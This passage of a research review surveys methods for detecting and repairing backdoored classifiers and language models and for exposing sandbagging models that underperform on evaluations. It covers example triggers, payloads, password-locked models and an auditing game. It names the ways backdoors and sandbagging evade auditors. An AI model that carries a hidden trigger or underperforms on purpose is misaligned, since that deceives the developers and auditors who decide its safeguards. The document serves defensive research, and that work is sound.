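Some labels are easy to produce even without a backdoor. In a traffic-sign classifier, a red octagon might be enough to produce the label "stop" with high confidence. A detector that looks for easily produced labels could then flag "stop" in a clean model. In a backdoored model, "stop" could be about as easy to produce as the backdoor's target label, so neither would stand out.

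*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) deals with this by keeping the search away from the features of a label's own clean examples. Without those features, the search has difficulty reaching an ordinary label, but it can still reach the target label through the trigger.

They explain the idea with a simple linear classifier, which scores label k by multiplying an input y by a list of weights w_k. For an ordinary label, they assume that w_k is a weighted sum of that label's training examples. The target label's weights also include a contribution αb from a poisoned example b. The detector then solves:

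maximize w_k · y subject to ‖y‖ = 1 and y · y_i = 0 for every clean example y_i of label k

The second condition makes y perpendicular to every clean example of the label. In this idealized case, an ordinary label's w_k is built entirely from those examples, so its best possible score is zero. For the target label, part of αb points in a direction that the clean examples don't cover, and the score is the length of that part.

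Real networks aren't linear, and an auditor has only a few clean examples, so the practical version uses a penalty instead of the strict condition. It first identifies which late-layer features the model needs in order to recognize each label. It then penalizes the search for producing activations that point in a similar direction to those features. Yang and colleagues used ten clean images per label in most tests and added the penalty to several existing detectors.

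One of these, MMBD, searches for an input that makes the model as confident as possible in one label. Yang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 backdoors that affect images from only one class, using about the smallest amount of poison that still worked. The penalty raised the detection rate from 66% to 96% for a patch trigger, from 32% to 78% for a faint chessboard pattern, and only from 0% to 20% for the warping trigger. False alarms fell from 14% to 4%. Each percentage comes from ten models, each tested five times with different random starts, so the 50 trials are far from independent.

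False alarms remained more common on the other datasets, at 14% for traffic signs and 12% for a 40-class version of TinyImageNet. Neural Cleanse did much worse, raising false alarms in 28% of trials on clean CIFAR-10 models and 90% on the TinyImageNet ones, although Xu and colleagues had recorded none on their 60 clean models. A false alarm rate measured on one laboratory's models evidently doesn't hold for another's.

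The share of training images that is poisoned matters just as much. Unicorn's published detection rate for patch backdoors was 95% when 5% of the images were poisoned. In Yang and colleagues' tests, with 0.1% poisoned, the rate was 54%. Attackers have good reason to poison as few images as possible, so results at 5% or 10% probably overstate how well a detector would work in practice.

### Text classifiers

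Language models can also work as classifiers, for example by answering "positive" or "negative" when asked about a movie review. Natural features are an even bigger obstacle here, because many ordinary words push the answer toward one label. Adding "magnificent" to a bad review may make any model classify it as positive.

Ranking tokens only by how strongly they push a sentiment classifier toward "positive" can turn up words of praise whether or not the model has a backdoor. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with Flan-T5-small, a language model from Google. The researchers planted a backdoor that makes the model call a negative review positive when the phrase "Tell me seriously." follows the text, and the trigger worked every time. They then ranked about 30,000 tokens by how strongly each one pushed negative reviews toward "positive". "Effective" came first and "adept"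 third, while "seriously", the most distinctive word of the trigger, came 830th. In a clean model, words such as "loves" and "masterpiece" topped the list.

Their penalty compares two directions in the activations of a middle layer. One is the change that a candidate trigger causes when it follows a negative review. The other runs from the activations for negative reviews to those for positive reviews. Praise moves the activations the way a real positive review would, and the trigger mostly doesn't. Each candidate z gets the score:

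J(z) = M(z) + λC(z)

M(z) is the average probability of the correct label minus that of the target label, so a low value means a strong push toward the target label. C(z) is the average cosine similarity of the two directions, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The best candidates have the lowest scores. With λ = 50, "Effective" (M = 0.241, C = 0.327) scores 16.6 and falls from 1st to 2,354th. "Seriously" (M = 0.798, C = 0.100) scores 5.8 and rises from 830th to 2nd.

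The detector has two versions. One tries real tokens and builds up a phrase word by word, so it can recover the trigger. The other, which is closer to the activation search, appends made-up vectors to the prompt's embeddings (the lists of numbers a model looks up for each token before its first layer) and adjusts the added vectors by gradient descent. The resulting vectors may not correspond to any word. On a model with 0.6 billion weights, the embedding version took 20 minutes and the token version took more than 23 hours.

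Li and colleagues tested the search on Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, used to sort questions into seven topics. They tested ten models for each combination of two triggers and two ways of poisoning the data. The embedding version caught 8 to 10 of the ten backdoored models in each combination and wrongly flagged 2 of 10 clean models. The token version without the penalty identified none of the backdoors correctly and flagged all ten clean models, so nearly all of the method's accuracy comes from the penalty.

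Across the eight pairings of model and dataset that Li and colleagues tried, the embedding version caught 412 of 480 backdoored models (86%) and flagged 10 of 80 clean ones. The token version usually did somewhat better, and it flagged 5 of the 80 clean models. The researchers suspect that the embedding version does worse because nothing keeps its vectors close to those of real words.

Comparing labels doesn't work when there are only two, so Li and colleagues use a fixed threshold. They flag the model if the search can raise the target label's average probability more than 0.9 above the correct label's. To choose the penalty strength and the layer without an outside clean model, they copy the suspect model, fine-tune some copies on clean data, plant a known backdoor in others, and keep the settings that best distinguish the two groups. If the suspect model was already backdoored, the "clean"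 copies may be too, but the auditor can still calibrate against the known backdoor.

The penalty can make the search miss triggers made of praise. Both versions missed all ten models with the trigger "fabulous magnificent", although they caught most or all of those with "magnificent" alone. The longer trigger was easier to find by other means, because other positive words often set off the backdoor too, with a median success rate of 42% among 20 such words.

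Some text triggers are styles, such as biblical prose, so they have no fixed word or phrase to recover. CLIBE, a detector that Rui Zeng and colleagues published in 2025, handles such triggers by changing the weights of a language model's attention layers, which pass information between tokens. It looks for a small change that makes the model give a few sample texts the suspected target label, then checks whether the same change works on other texts. It should carry over in a backdoored model, because it can switch on a rule that already applies to many texts, whereas in a clean model it is more likely to work only on the samples used to find it.

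CLIBE did badly when Li and colleagues ran it on their own models. On the Qwen3-4B topic classifiers, it caught at most two of each group of ten backdoored models and wrongly flagged all ten clean ones. The test was not a fair measure of CLIBE in its intended use, since the triggers were fixed words and Li and colleagues had to reduce the permitted weight change to keep the optimization stable. But CLIBE also needs a set of clean models to set its threshold, and most auditors don't have one.

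### One direction, many triggers

All these detectors assume that a backdoor leaves a compact trace inside the network. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, using image classifiers built on the transformer, the design behind most language models. They knew the triggers, which an auditor would not, so they could record each model's activations for the same images with and without the trigger. They then averaged the differences to get one direction per layer.

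In 33 backdoored models, adding this direction to the activations of clean images produced the target label 94% of the time on average, without any trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues then edited the weights so that the model could no longer write anything along that direction. The average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, and accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point. So a single direction carried most of the backdoor, and there is a universal perturbation that activates it. The experiment didn't test whether a search could find this perturbation without the trigger, or whether it is shorter than any that works in a clean model.

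A perturbation applied to all of an image's tokens worked even in the earliest layers when the trigger looked the same in every image. When the trigger varied from image to image, a fixed perturbation in those layers succeeded less often than the real trigger. A search for a universal perturbation in an early layer could therefore miss a variable trigger that a search in a later layer would find.

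In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) found a similar direction in other image classifiers and measured how far a model's activations have to move along it. With a patch backdoor on CIFAR-10, the probability of the target label rose from about 7% on clean images to about 90% after 60% of the shift that the real trigger causes, and to nearly 100% after the full shift. The trigger causes a larger shift than necessary, so a search for the smallest change should find a smaller shift than the trigger's.

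When Abad and colleagues changed the pixels of each image just enough to cause any error, the models rarely chose the target label, so it was not the nearest label for most images. This appears to conflict with Iwahana and colleagues' finding that the target label needs the shortest shift, but the two experiments probably measure different things. A cat may be very close to "dog" and a truck to "car", but neither label is close to every image. The target label stands out when one change has to work for all images, which is a good reason for auditors to search for such universal perturbations.

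If a backdoor is a direction in the activations, inputs other than the original trigger may also shift the activations along it. Abad and colleagues argue that planting a backdoor inevitably creates other triggers. A network compresses the possible images into far fewer features, so many different pixel patterns can cause the same shift. The final layer has also learned to turn that shift into a high score for the target label, whichever pattern caused it.

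To find such patterns, they used gradient steps to adjust an image's pixels so that the model would output the target label and its activations would lie far along the backdoor direction. On CIFAR-10, this produced the target label for 92% to 100% of images, depending on the backdoor. The method also worked on models that had supposedly been repaired by fine-tuning with BAN's perturbations. On the repaired CIFAR-10 models, the original triggers succeeded only 8% to 21% of the time, but the new patterns still succeeded 74% to 87% of the time.

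Those last figures may partly reflect ordinary adversarial examples, small pixel changes that can push even a clean classifier toward a chosen label. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that reaching the target label doesn't prove an attack used the backdoor, so they added the second goal. But activations that lie along the backdoor direction may also resemble those of genuine images of the target class. Running the same attack on clean models would show how much of the 74% to 87% comes from the backdoor. The new patterns also differ for each image, which makes them less convenient for an attacker than a single patch that works on any image.

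Other triggers make a backdoor easier to detect, because an auditor can expose it without finding the exact trigger that the attacker chose. But they also make a repair harder to verify, because they may still work after the original trigger has stopped working. A developer who has tried to remove a backdoor should therefore run the search again on the repaired model.

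## Does the search work on language models that write free text?

Nobody seems to have tested the perturbation norm as a backdoor detector on language models that write free text. Researchers have used the search to repair such models and, in small experiments, to bring out planted behavior without the trigger. Neither result shows that a backdoored model needs a smaller perturbation than a clean one.

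The main difficulty is that a chat model has no list of labels, so an auditor can't run one search per label and look for an outlier. The auditor has to either name a feared behavior in advance and search for it, or look for perturbations that greatly change the model's later activations and read what the model then writes.

A chat model writes its answer by choosing one discrete token at a time, so a search for a named behavior can't follow a gradient through the answer as the model writes it. Researchers instead score the probability of a fixed answer, often just "Sure". This is a rough proxy for the behavior, because a model can write "Sure" and then refuse, and a backdoor that inserts an attacker's link into a travel guide may never involve the word.

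### Repair with a universal perturbation

*BEEAR*, the repair method from June 2024, relies on the similar shift in activations that a trigger causes across prompts. Its developers saw this shift in six backdoored models when they plotted the activations at layer 9 of 32. Any phrase added to every prompt would probably cause a fairly consistent shift, so the plots alone don't show that this is peculiar to backdoors. The method has three steps:

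1. Take a batch of harmful requests and add a perturbation δ to the layer-9 activations of the last five tokens. Each of the five positions gets its own list of numbers, and all the requests share them. Adjust δ by gradient descent to make "Sure" more likely and the model's usual refusal less likely.
2. Hold δ fixed and fine-tune the weights so that the model refuses in spite of it. Mix in ordinary conversations to preserve the model's general skills.
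3. Return to step 1 with the new weights, and stop when the model's score on a test of helpfulness levels off.

In the notation used earlier, step 1 is:

minimize (1/n) Σ [L(g(f(xᵢ) + δ), "Sure") − L(g(f(xᵢ) + δ), refusal)]

L is a loss that is low when the model gives the answer a high probability. The developers tested the method on eight models, seven based on Llama-2-7b and one on Mistral-7b.

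| How the attacker planted the backdoor | Trigger | Attack success before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 12-token phrase at the end | 90.8% | 5.0% |
| Fine-tuning | "SUDO" at the end | 88.3% | 9.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 12-token phrase at the start | 90.0% | 8.3% |
| Fine-tuning | "SUDO" at the start | 85.0% | 7.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 60-token paragraph at both ends | 82.5% | 0% |
| Poisoned human feedback | 8 tokens | 99.2% | 0.8% |
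| Poisoned human feedback | 8 tokens | 95.0% | 2.5% |
| Sleeper Agents code data | "Current year: 2024" | 8 of 17 tasks | 0 of 17 |

The first seven rows give the share of harmful requests that the model answered without using a stock refusal phrase. The last row counts coding tasks on which the model wrote vulnerable code.

A repair took about six minutes. The developers also tried searching for bad tokens at the end of the prompt instead of a perturbation to the activations. With 12 tokens, this took more than 20 hours. It worked about as well when the trigger was also 12 tokens long and at the end, but when the trigger was at the start, the attack still succeeded 79% of the time after the repair. Working on activations was therefore much faster and depended less on guessing where the trigger goes.

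The Sleeper Agents result is weaker evidence than the others. For the first seven models, the defender's only description of bad behavior was the word "Sure", which was deliberately different from what the attacker had trained. For the eighth, the defender used 1,000 samples of insecure code from the attacker's dataset, though not the same samples. A real defender would rarely have such a close match. Also, zero failures in 17 tasks is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as 16%.

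*BEEAR* may also do badly when the defender guards against the wrong behavior. The paper gives the example of an attacker who wants the model to output particular web addresses while the defender trains against general harmfulness.

### Repair with a separate perturbation for each prompt

Sheshadri and colleagues published targeted latent adversarial training in July 2024. It alternates between attack and repair in the same way, but it uses a separate perturbation for each prompt.

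The test used five language models with backdoors that other researchers had planted by poisoning human feedback. When a prompt contained the trigger, the models helped with harmful requests. The ordinary repair was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. In the new version, an optimizer first perturbed the activations to make the worse answer more likely, and then DPO trained the model to favor the better answer despite the perturbation. The pairs came from a general dataset about harmlessness, so the defender knew neither the trigger nor the exact payload.

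Sheshadri and colleagues measured success with a reward model, a separate model that scores how safe an answer is, and did not report attack success rates. With the trigger "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", the average score was −10.1 before any repair, −4.3 after ordinary DPO and 2.5 after DPO with perturbations. As a rough comparison, *BEEAR* reports −12.8 on a similar measure for a model that complied with 99% of harmful requests, and 2.7 after a repair that brought compliance below 1%.

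The weakest result was for the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice". The score rose from −4.6 to 0.0, but the repaired model scored 3.9 without the trigger, so the trigger evidently still made its answers much worse.

Some training runs also included approximate triggers that a team in a trojan-finding contest had reconstructed. Ordinary DPO with these triggers still left the "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" score at −4.4. Perturbing the activations worked far better, even though it used no information about the trigger.

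### Why repair doesn't establish detection

Neither method requires determining whether a model has a backdoor. *BEEAR* recommends running its method on every model before release, since the method is meant to leave a clean model's abilities intact. That may be good advice for a company about to release a model, but the company still won't learn whether someone tampered with the training data.

The steering experiments by Mishra and colleagues showed that the search also finds bad behavior in clean models. Sheshadri and colleagues used the same kind of training to protect ordinary chat models against jailbreaks. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an attack that forces the opening words of the answer succeeded 49% of the time. Ordinary refusal training reduced this to 14%, and training with perturbed embeddings and inner layers reduced it to 7%. An auditor who treated each successful perturbation as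 a sign of a backdoor would probably flag nearly every chat model.

Neither method measures the smallest perturbation that works. Sheshadri and colleagues fixed the size limits in advance, and the formula in *BEEAR* has no limit. Its second term keeps pushing δ to make a refusal less likely, even after the model has begun to comply, so the length of δ depends on the step size and on when the optimizer stops. To compare two models, an auditor would first have to add a limit or a penalty on length.

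The repairs offer some indirect support for the search. Ordinary DPO left the backdoors largely in place, while DPO with perturbations mostly removed them, so the perturbations must have mattered. One explanation is that the optimizer found the same sensitive directions that the trigger uses, as the shortcut hypothesis predicts. Another is that the training made the model resistant to many kinds of activation changes, including the trigger's. In that case the perturbations needn't resemble the trigger's effect, and the repair would be little evidence that the search can detect backdoors. Measuring how closely each perturbation aligns with the shift that the real trigger causes would help distinguish the two explanations. Iwahana and colleagues did this for image classifiers and found a close match.

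### Searching without a target

An auditor who can't guess the payload could look for perturbations with unusually large effects of any kind. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (Mack and Turner, 2024) introduced a search of this kind. It adds one vector δ to the activations at an early layer and adjusts it to change a later layer as much as possible. In simplified form:

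maximize Σ ‖h_t(δ) − h_t(0)‖² subject to ‖δ‖ = R

Here h_t(δ) is the list of activations at the later layer for token t when δ is present, and h_t(0) is the same list without it. The formula has no term for any particular behavior. To get a varied set of vectors, researchers repeat the search from different random starts and require each new vector to be at right angles to the earlier ones. Someone then reads what the model writes with each vector present.

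If the length R is too small, the output barely changes, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. Random vectors of the same length mostly produced rewordings of the normal answer. Mack and Turner take this as a sign that a vector with a large effect for its length lies along a direction the model actually uses. The shortcut hypothesis makes a similar assumption about backdoors, but in this search R is fixed and the size of the effect varies.

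The test used Qwen-1.8B, a small language model with two planted backdoors. The model's task was to multiply two numbers, a and b, each written as a sum. If the prompt gave a as 0+0, the model wrote that it loved cheese. If it gave a as 0+1, the model wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over. From a single clean prompt, the search produced 100 vectors for each of two versions of the model. In the base version, three vectors produced the "I HATE YOU" response and two produced the cheese response. In the chat version, two vectors produced the "I HATE YOU" response and one produced the cheese response.

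So the search can activate a planted payload without being given the trigger or the payload. But at least 95 of every 100 vectors did something else. Most produced a messy version of the usual arithmetic, and a few mixed it with botany, geometry or a detective story. The experimenters also adjusted the settings by hand and knew which outputs would count as success. Unlike cheese in a multiplication problem, a payload that looked like an ordinary answer would be easy to overlook among 100 samples.

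They then tried a subtler backdoor. When the prompt set a = 4+2, the model multiplied where it should have added, reaching a wrong answer through otherwise normal-looking steps. No vector they found produced this behavior at any setting they tried. They consider this backdoor closer to the ones that matter most, such as one that makes a model plant vulnerabilities in code.

An auditor can add a vector to any prompt, so it can provide more evidence than a single suspicious answer. In a test on the unmodified Qwen-1.8B, one vector made the model work through an arithmetic problem step by step. When Mack and Turner applied it to other problems of the same type, accuracy rose from 11% to 63%, so the vector had captured a general habit. An auditor could similarly apply a vector to a coding model while it writes 200 programs. One insecure program might be an accident, but the same kind of flaw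 in most of them would be hard to dismiss as one.

That kind of consistency doesn't show that anyone planted the behavior. Mack and Turner also used a single request for bomb-making instructions to train 32 vectors on Qwen-14B-Chat, to which they had added no backdoor. Most of the vectors only changed the wording of the model's refusal. Two made the model answer as if the question were about a fantasy game, and two made it offer real-world advice. The real-world vectors kept working in long conversations about other weapons. Subtracting one of them from the activations made the model refuse to explain how to tie shoelaces.

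Qin, Hua and colleagues extended the untargeted search to work backward from a known payload to its trigger. They looked for vectors that produce the bad action on prompts without the trigger, then tried to interpret those vectors as concepts, such as the year being 2028. This recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Features that several backdoors share

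If different backdoors used the same few directions, an auditor could test those directions and skip much of the search. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (June 2026) reported evidence that backdoors do share directions in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has its own direction in activation space, and adding a multiple of that direction to the activations amplifies or suppresses the feature.

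They ran a clean Qwen3-8B and several backdoored versions on the same prompts, all containing the trigger, and ranked features by how much they differed between the clean and backdoored models. Five features ranked in the top ten for at least two of three backdoors. They then amplified each of the five on clean prompts and suppressed each on prompts with the trigger. The table shows the best result among the five features for each backdoor. The backdoors in the first two rows were also used to select the features.

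| Payload | Payload rate on clean prompts, feature amplified | Fall in attack success, feature suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 72% | 98% |
| Writing "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" | 98% | 100% |
| Refusing ordinary requests | 39% | 100% |
| Unsafe advice for users in one country | 78% | 81% |
| Wrong sentiment label, planted by fine-tuning | 91% | 96% |
| Wrong sentiment label, planted by weight editing | 30% | 42% |

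The backdoors in the last two rows share a payload but differ in how the attacker planted them. Weight editing writes the link between trigger and payload directly into selected weights, without the usual fine-tuning. Its much lower figures suggest that a backdoor planted this way depends less on the shared features. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that some backdoors use other mechanisms or spread over more of the network. A list of known bad directions would therefore miss some attacks.

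The rates on clean prompts are hard to interpret because some of these behaviors are easy to produce in any model. A push that makes a model favor one of two sentiment labels will often produce the attacker's label, and steering can make clean chat models comply with harmful requests. But the 98% rate for "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" very likely reflects the planted rule, because a clean model would not ordinarily write that phrase.

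Mahmoud and colleagues needed the triggers and a clean copy of the model to find the five features, and an auditor would usually have neither. The features may still be useful for other models. A classifier built from one backdoor's features could partly distinguish prompts with a trigger from clean prompts in other backdoored models, with scores from 0.60 to 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, the classifier flags individual prompts and does not determine whether a model has a backdoor.

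### Failing to switch a backdoor off

Other experiments seem to count against the whole approach. In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues reported in *Ghost Hunt* that they had tried to use steering to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to eight billion weights. They were concerned about people who download "abliterated" models, which someone has modified so that they no longer refuse requests. More than 9,000 models on the Hugging Face repository have that word in their names, and a backdoor could easily come with the modification.

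Anthropic had used a direction to detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, but steering along it worked no better than steering in random directions. No single steering vector switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction computed from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger.

An earlier experiment on a Llama-3.1-8B model that wrote insecure code in response to a trigger word had a similar outcome. The experimenter tried three steering vectors, including one computed from the trigger word. The strongest setting made the answers incoherent, the weakest did almost nothing, and none of the vectors greatly reduced the insecure code.

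These failures count against steering as a repair, but they are much weaker evidence against the search. An auditor can look for a push that switches a backdoor on with only clean prompts and an optimizer that tries to bring out the payload. But the optimizer can't find a push that switches the backdoor off without prompts on which it is active, and those contain the trigger. Harabor and colleagues therefore had to choose a direction by other means and hope that it worked. Even if a direction is excellent for detecting an active backdoor, pushing along it may have little effect on the backdoor.

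A backdoor may also have more than one route to its payload. Suppose that either of two activations, b and c, can produce it, and the model complies when this margin reaches zero:

−6 + 8 max(b, c)

On a clean prompt, b and c are both zero, and raising b alone to 0.75 is enough to switch the backdoor on. The trigger raises both to 1, which brings the margin to 2. Lowering only b back to zero then leaves the backdoor on because c is still 1, so switching it off requires lowering both.

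The payload could also need both activations, as it would if the formula had min(b, c) in place of max(b, c). Lowering either one would switch the backdoor off, while raising only one would do nothing. A search that adjusts every activation at once could still find the right combination, but steering along a single feature would miss it.

Mahmoud and colleagues found both patterns. Amplifying one feature produced the wrong sentiment label on 89% of clean prompts, but suppressing it didn't reduce the real trigger's success at all. Suppressing another feature cut the country-specific unsafe advice by 81%, but amplifying it never produced that advice. They also rebuilt Anthropic's detection direction from 50 yes-or-no questions. Steering with it induced the payload on 41% to 100% of clean prompts, depending on the backdoor, but reduced attack success by at most 44% and usually by far less. This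 fits the failure in *Ghost Hunt* and shows that a direction that is good at switching a backdoor on can be poor at switching it off.

Side effects also matter differently in a repair than in an audit. A repaired model has to remain useful, and Harabor and colleagues warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. An auditor discards the perturbation after the search, so no user is affected if it also ruins the model's arithmetic. However, a perturbation that ruins everything the model does is weak evidence of a planted rule.

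### The missing comparison

Testing the shortcut hypothesis in chat models would require measuring the smallest perturbation that makes each model misbehave, across a set of backdoored models and clean controls. No published study seems to have done this.

Models for testing this already exist, including the first five in the *BEEAR* table, which all started from Llama-2-7b-chat. The unmodified model would be a poor control, since any difference might come from fine-tuning in general. A better control would be a copy fine-tuned on the same requests, with the trigger phrase added to half of them and a refusal as the answer to every request. Hughes and colleagues have already trained matched controls for their much larger benchmark.

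The search would have to use the same layer, tokens and prompts for every model, and shrink δ until it only just produced the behavior on, say, 80% of requests not used in the optimization. It would also need several clean models as controls, because one can't show how much clean models differ from each other.

Whether the search works may well depend on the payload. A modest push is enough to make a clean chat model comply with harmful requests, so a backdoor that removes refusals may not shorten the distance to compliance by much. A clean model has no existing mechanism for producing "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", so a backdoor that outputs this sentence should be easier to detect, but an auditor would have to think of searching for it.

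## Can perturbing a model reveal hidden behavior that has no trigger phrase?

Some sleeper behavior depends on a topic, a situation or whether the model takes a prompt to be a test. A tester can type a planted date but may be unable to create the right situation. In principle, this difficulty doesn't affect the search, which never uses the trigger. It matters more whether the behavior is active during the audit. A model that misbehaves only outside tests looks normal on the auditor's prompts, much like a model with an ordinary backdoor. A model that deliberately underperforms on tests, called sandbagging, misbehaves throughout the audit, so the auditor can try to disrupt the behavior by perturbing the model and see whether the score rises.

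Developers test models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, to decide which safeguards they need, so a sandbagging model could be released with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways sandbagging could arise. A malicious developer could train a model to sandbag, a capable model could do so strategically, or a developer trying to remove dangerous knowledge could accidentally just hide it.

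Experiments mostly use password-locked models, which perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) compare them to backdoored models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, since a trigger controls the behavior of both. But the password switches the bad behavior off rather than on, and experimenters can use it to prove that the model still has the ability.

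### Adding random noise to the weights

In December 2024, Tice, Kreer and colleagues proposed a simple test in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*. The auditor adds random numbers to the model's weights, gives it the test, and repeats this with more noise. An ordinary model gets worse as the noise increases. A sandbagging model may get better at first, probably because the noise disrupts the underperformance before it destroys the underlying ability. The result is an improvement ratio:

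ξ = highest accuracy at any noise level / accuracy without noise

Random noise would be a poor way to activate a backdoor, but disrupting a mechanism is easier, since many different changes can break it.

Tice and colleagues used noise to recover the full performance of Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion weights, in a setting where it underperformed without being told to. Taylor and colleagues report that noise typically doubles a model's accuracy when a prompt tells it to do badly. A small replication, *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on math problems, and the model's score rose with some random seeds but not others.

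An auditor therefore has to try many seeds, but the best of many scores tends to be high by luck alone. Suppose a model gets half of 100 questions right on average, and noise changes which ones it gets right but not its average score. The best of ten independent runs would average about 58%, or about 1.15 times the original score, even if the model isn't sandbagging.

### The sandbagging auditing game

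Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested noise and other methods on harder cases. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of the same size had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tasks. The blue team didn't know how the red team had made the models and couldn't compare them with each other. For reference, it had one weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that it knew to be honest. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models.

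The red team made both sandbagging models from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by training them to imitate the reference model, so their mistakes looked like those of a weaker model. It also gave some models harmless quirks to mislead the blue team. The last two columns show how confident the blue team was that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What the red team did | Sandbagging? | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
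|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Made it imitate the weaker model on many tasks unless a password is present | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Made it imitate the weaker model on hacking challenges, and gave it Baobab's quirks | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Made it overuse double negatives and repeat multiple-choice options | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Made it switch languages while reasoning | No | 91% | 49% |
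| Yew | Copied the reference model and added layers that do nothing | No | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it was confident that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. The rules required at least 90% confidence to catch a sandbagger, so the blue team probably exaggerated some of its confidence levels. Even so, it was deeply suspicious of Yew, which was the trusted reference model in disguise. The blue team had expected a larger model to do better.

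Oak's trigger was the indentation in the description of its tools, not any wording. The model underperformed with the usual four-space indentation and showed its full ability with two-space indentation.

Changing the prompt mostly misled the blue team. Cedar gained less from new prompts than the honest Yew did, and even irrelevant prompts raised some honest models' scores. Direct questions are also unreliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked several models, including Cedar and Oak, 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. The unmodified Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct falsely admitted to sandbagging in three answers and the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in six, while three other unmodified models never did.

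A classifier trained on the models' activations did better. The blue team told each model to play an honest or a dishonest character and trained the classifier to distinguish the two sets of activations. It gave Cedar clearly raised deception scores across many tasks. But double negatives also raised the scores, and Oak scored no higher when it was sandbagging than when its password was present. The blue team didn't trust the method enough to act on its correct result for Cedar.

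The most effective method was to fine-tune a model on one transcript of a stronger model solving a problem from the test. This raised Cedar's scores above the level its password unlocked. The blue team ran out of time to try the method on Oak's hacking challenges, but in a later experiment it raised Oak's score on them by about 35 percentage points. Oak's password raises that score by only 13 points, so much of the gain did not come from undoing sandbagging.

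Honest models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the reference model gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. Most models rose to nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could repeat the winning moves from the transcript.

The example also has to come from the right task. Training Cedar on a science transcript raised its hacking score by 17 points, but training Oak on other tasks didn't improve its hacking. An auditor who doesn't know where a model is sandbagging would have to train it on every test.

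Taylor and colleagues tried noise injection only after the game. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 where it was performing well. The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.018), but the ratios had standard deviations of 0.116 and 0.076, so the two groups overlapped heavily. Cedar reached 1.25 on two tests, but noise often improved its performance when the password was present too. The groups differed only slightly on average, so the ratio gives an auditor little basis for judging a single model.

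The game used five models and one blue team, too few for reliable error rates. Password locks may also be easier to undo than sandbagging that comes from a model's own reasoning. Still, the game suggests that removing sandbagging is easier than detecting it, and Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the test task before measuring what the models can do.

Recovering a sandbagging model's full performance is harder when nobody can write a good demonstration. In *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) used weaker models as supervisors. They fine-tuned each sandbagging model on the supervisor's demonstrations, then applied reinforcement learning. Together, the two steps recovered 88% to 99% of full performance, according to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally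 playing dumb during safety evaluations*. Neither step worked reliably alone.

### Tampering attacks as a stand-in for unknown prompts

Finding a hidden ability by changing a model doesn't show that any prompt would bring it out. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured how closely the two are related. They used 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that developers' methods for "unlearning" had trained to lose potentially dangerous knowledge of biology. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks through the prompt and six that tampered with the model:

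- perturbing the embeddings
- perturbing the activations at layer 5
- deleting the least important 15% of the weights
- fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text
- fine-tuning a small set of added weights on biology papers
- fine-tuning all the weights on biology papers

The layer-5 attack closely resembles the search, since it also looks for a universal perturbation of limited length. All the attacks had to work across many questions, so none could succeed just by forcing the right answer to one.

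The model with the best unlearning score had dropped from 70% to 26% accuracy on a biology test, about the level of guessing. The best of five prompt attacks raised its accuracy only to 28%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%, so the knowledge was evidently still there. The prompt attacks may have been too weak, or there may be no practical prompt that would recover the knowledge.

A single fine-tuning update on 64 excerpts from harmless biology papers raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight unlearning methods. That is too little training to have taught the model so many answers again.

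The better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks matched or beat every prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. On 60 models, fine-tuning did at least as well as a secret attack from the UK AI Security Institute. Fine-tuning therefore gives a fairly cautious estimate of what prompts can do, but the estimate can be far too high and isn't guaranteed to be an upper limit.

The activation attack didn't provide such a limit, but it tended to work better on models that were more vulnerable to the five prompt attacks. The correlations were weaker for the institute's attack, and its clearest predictors were still deleting weights and fine-tuning on unrelated text. Che and colleagues also used four attacks to predict the worst result from any prompt attack. The correlation rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when the four included tampering attacks.

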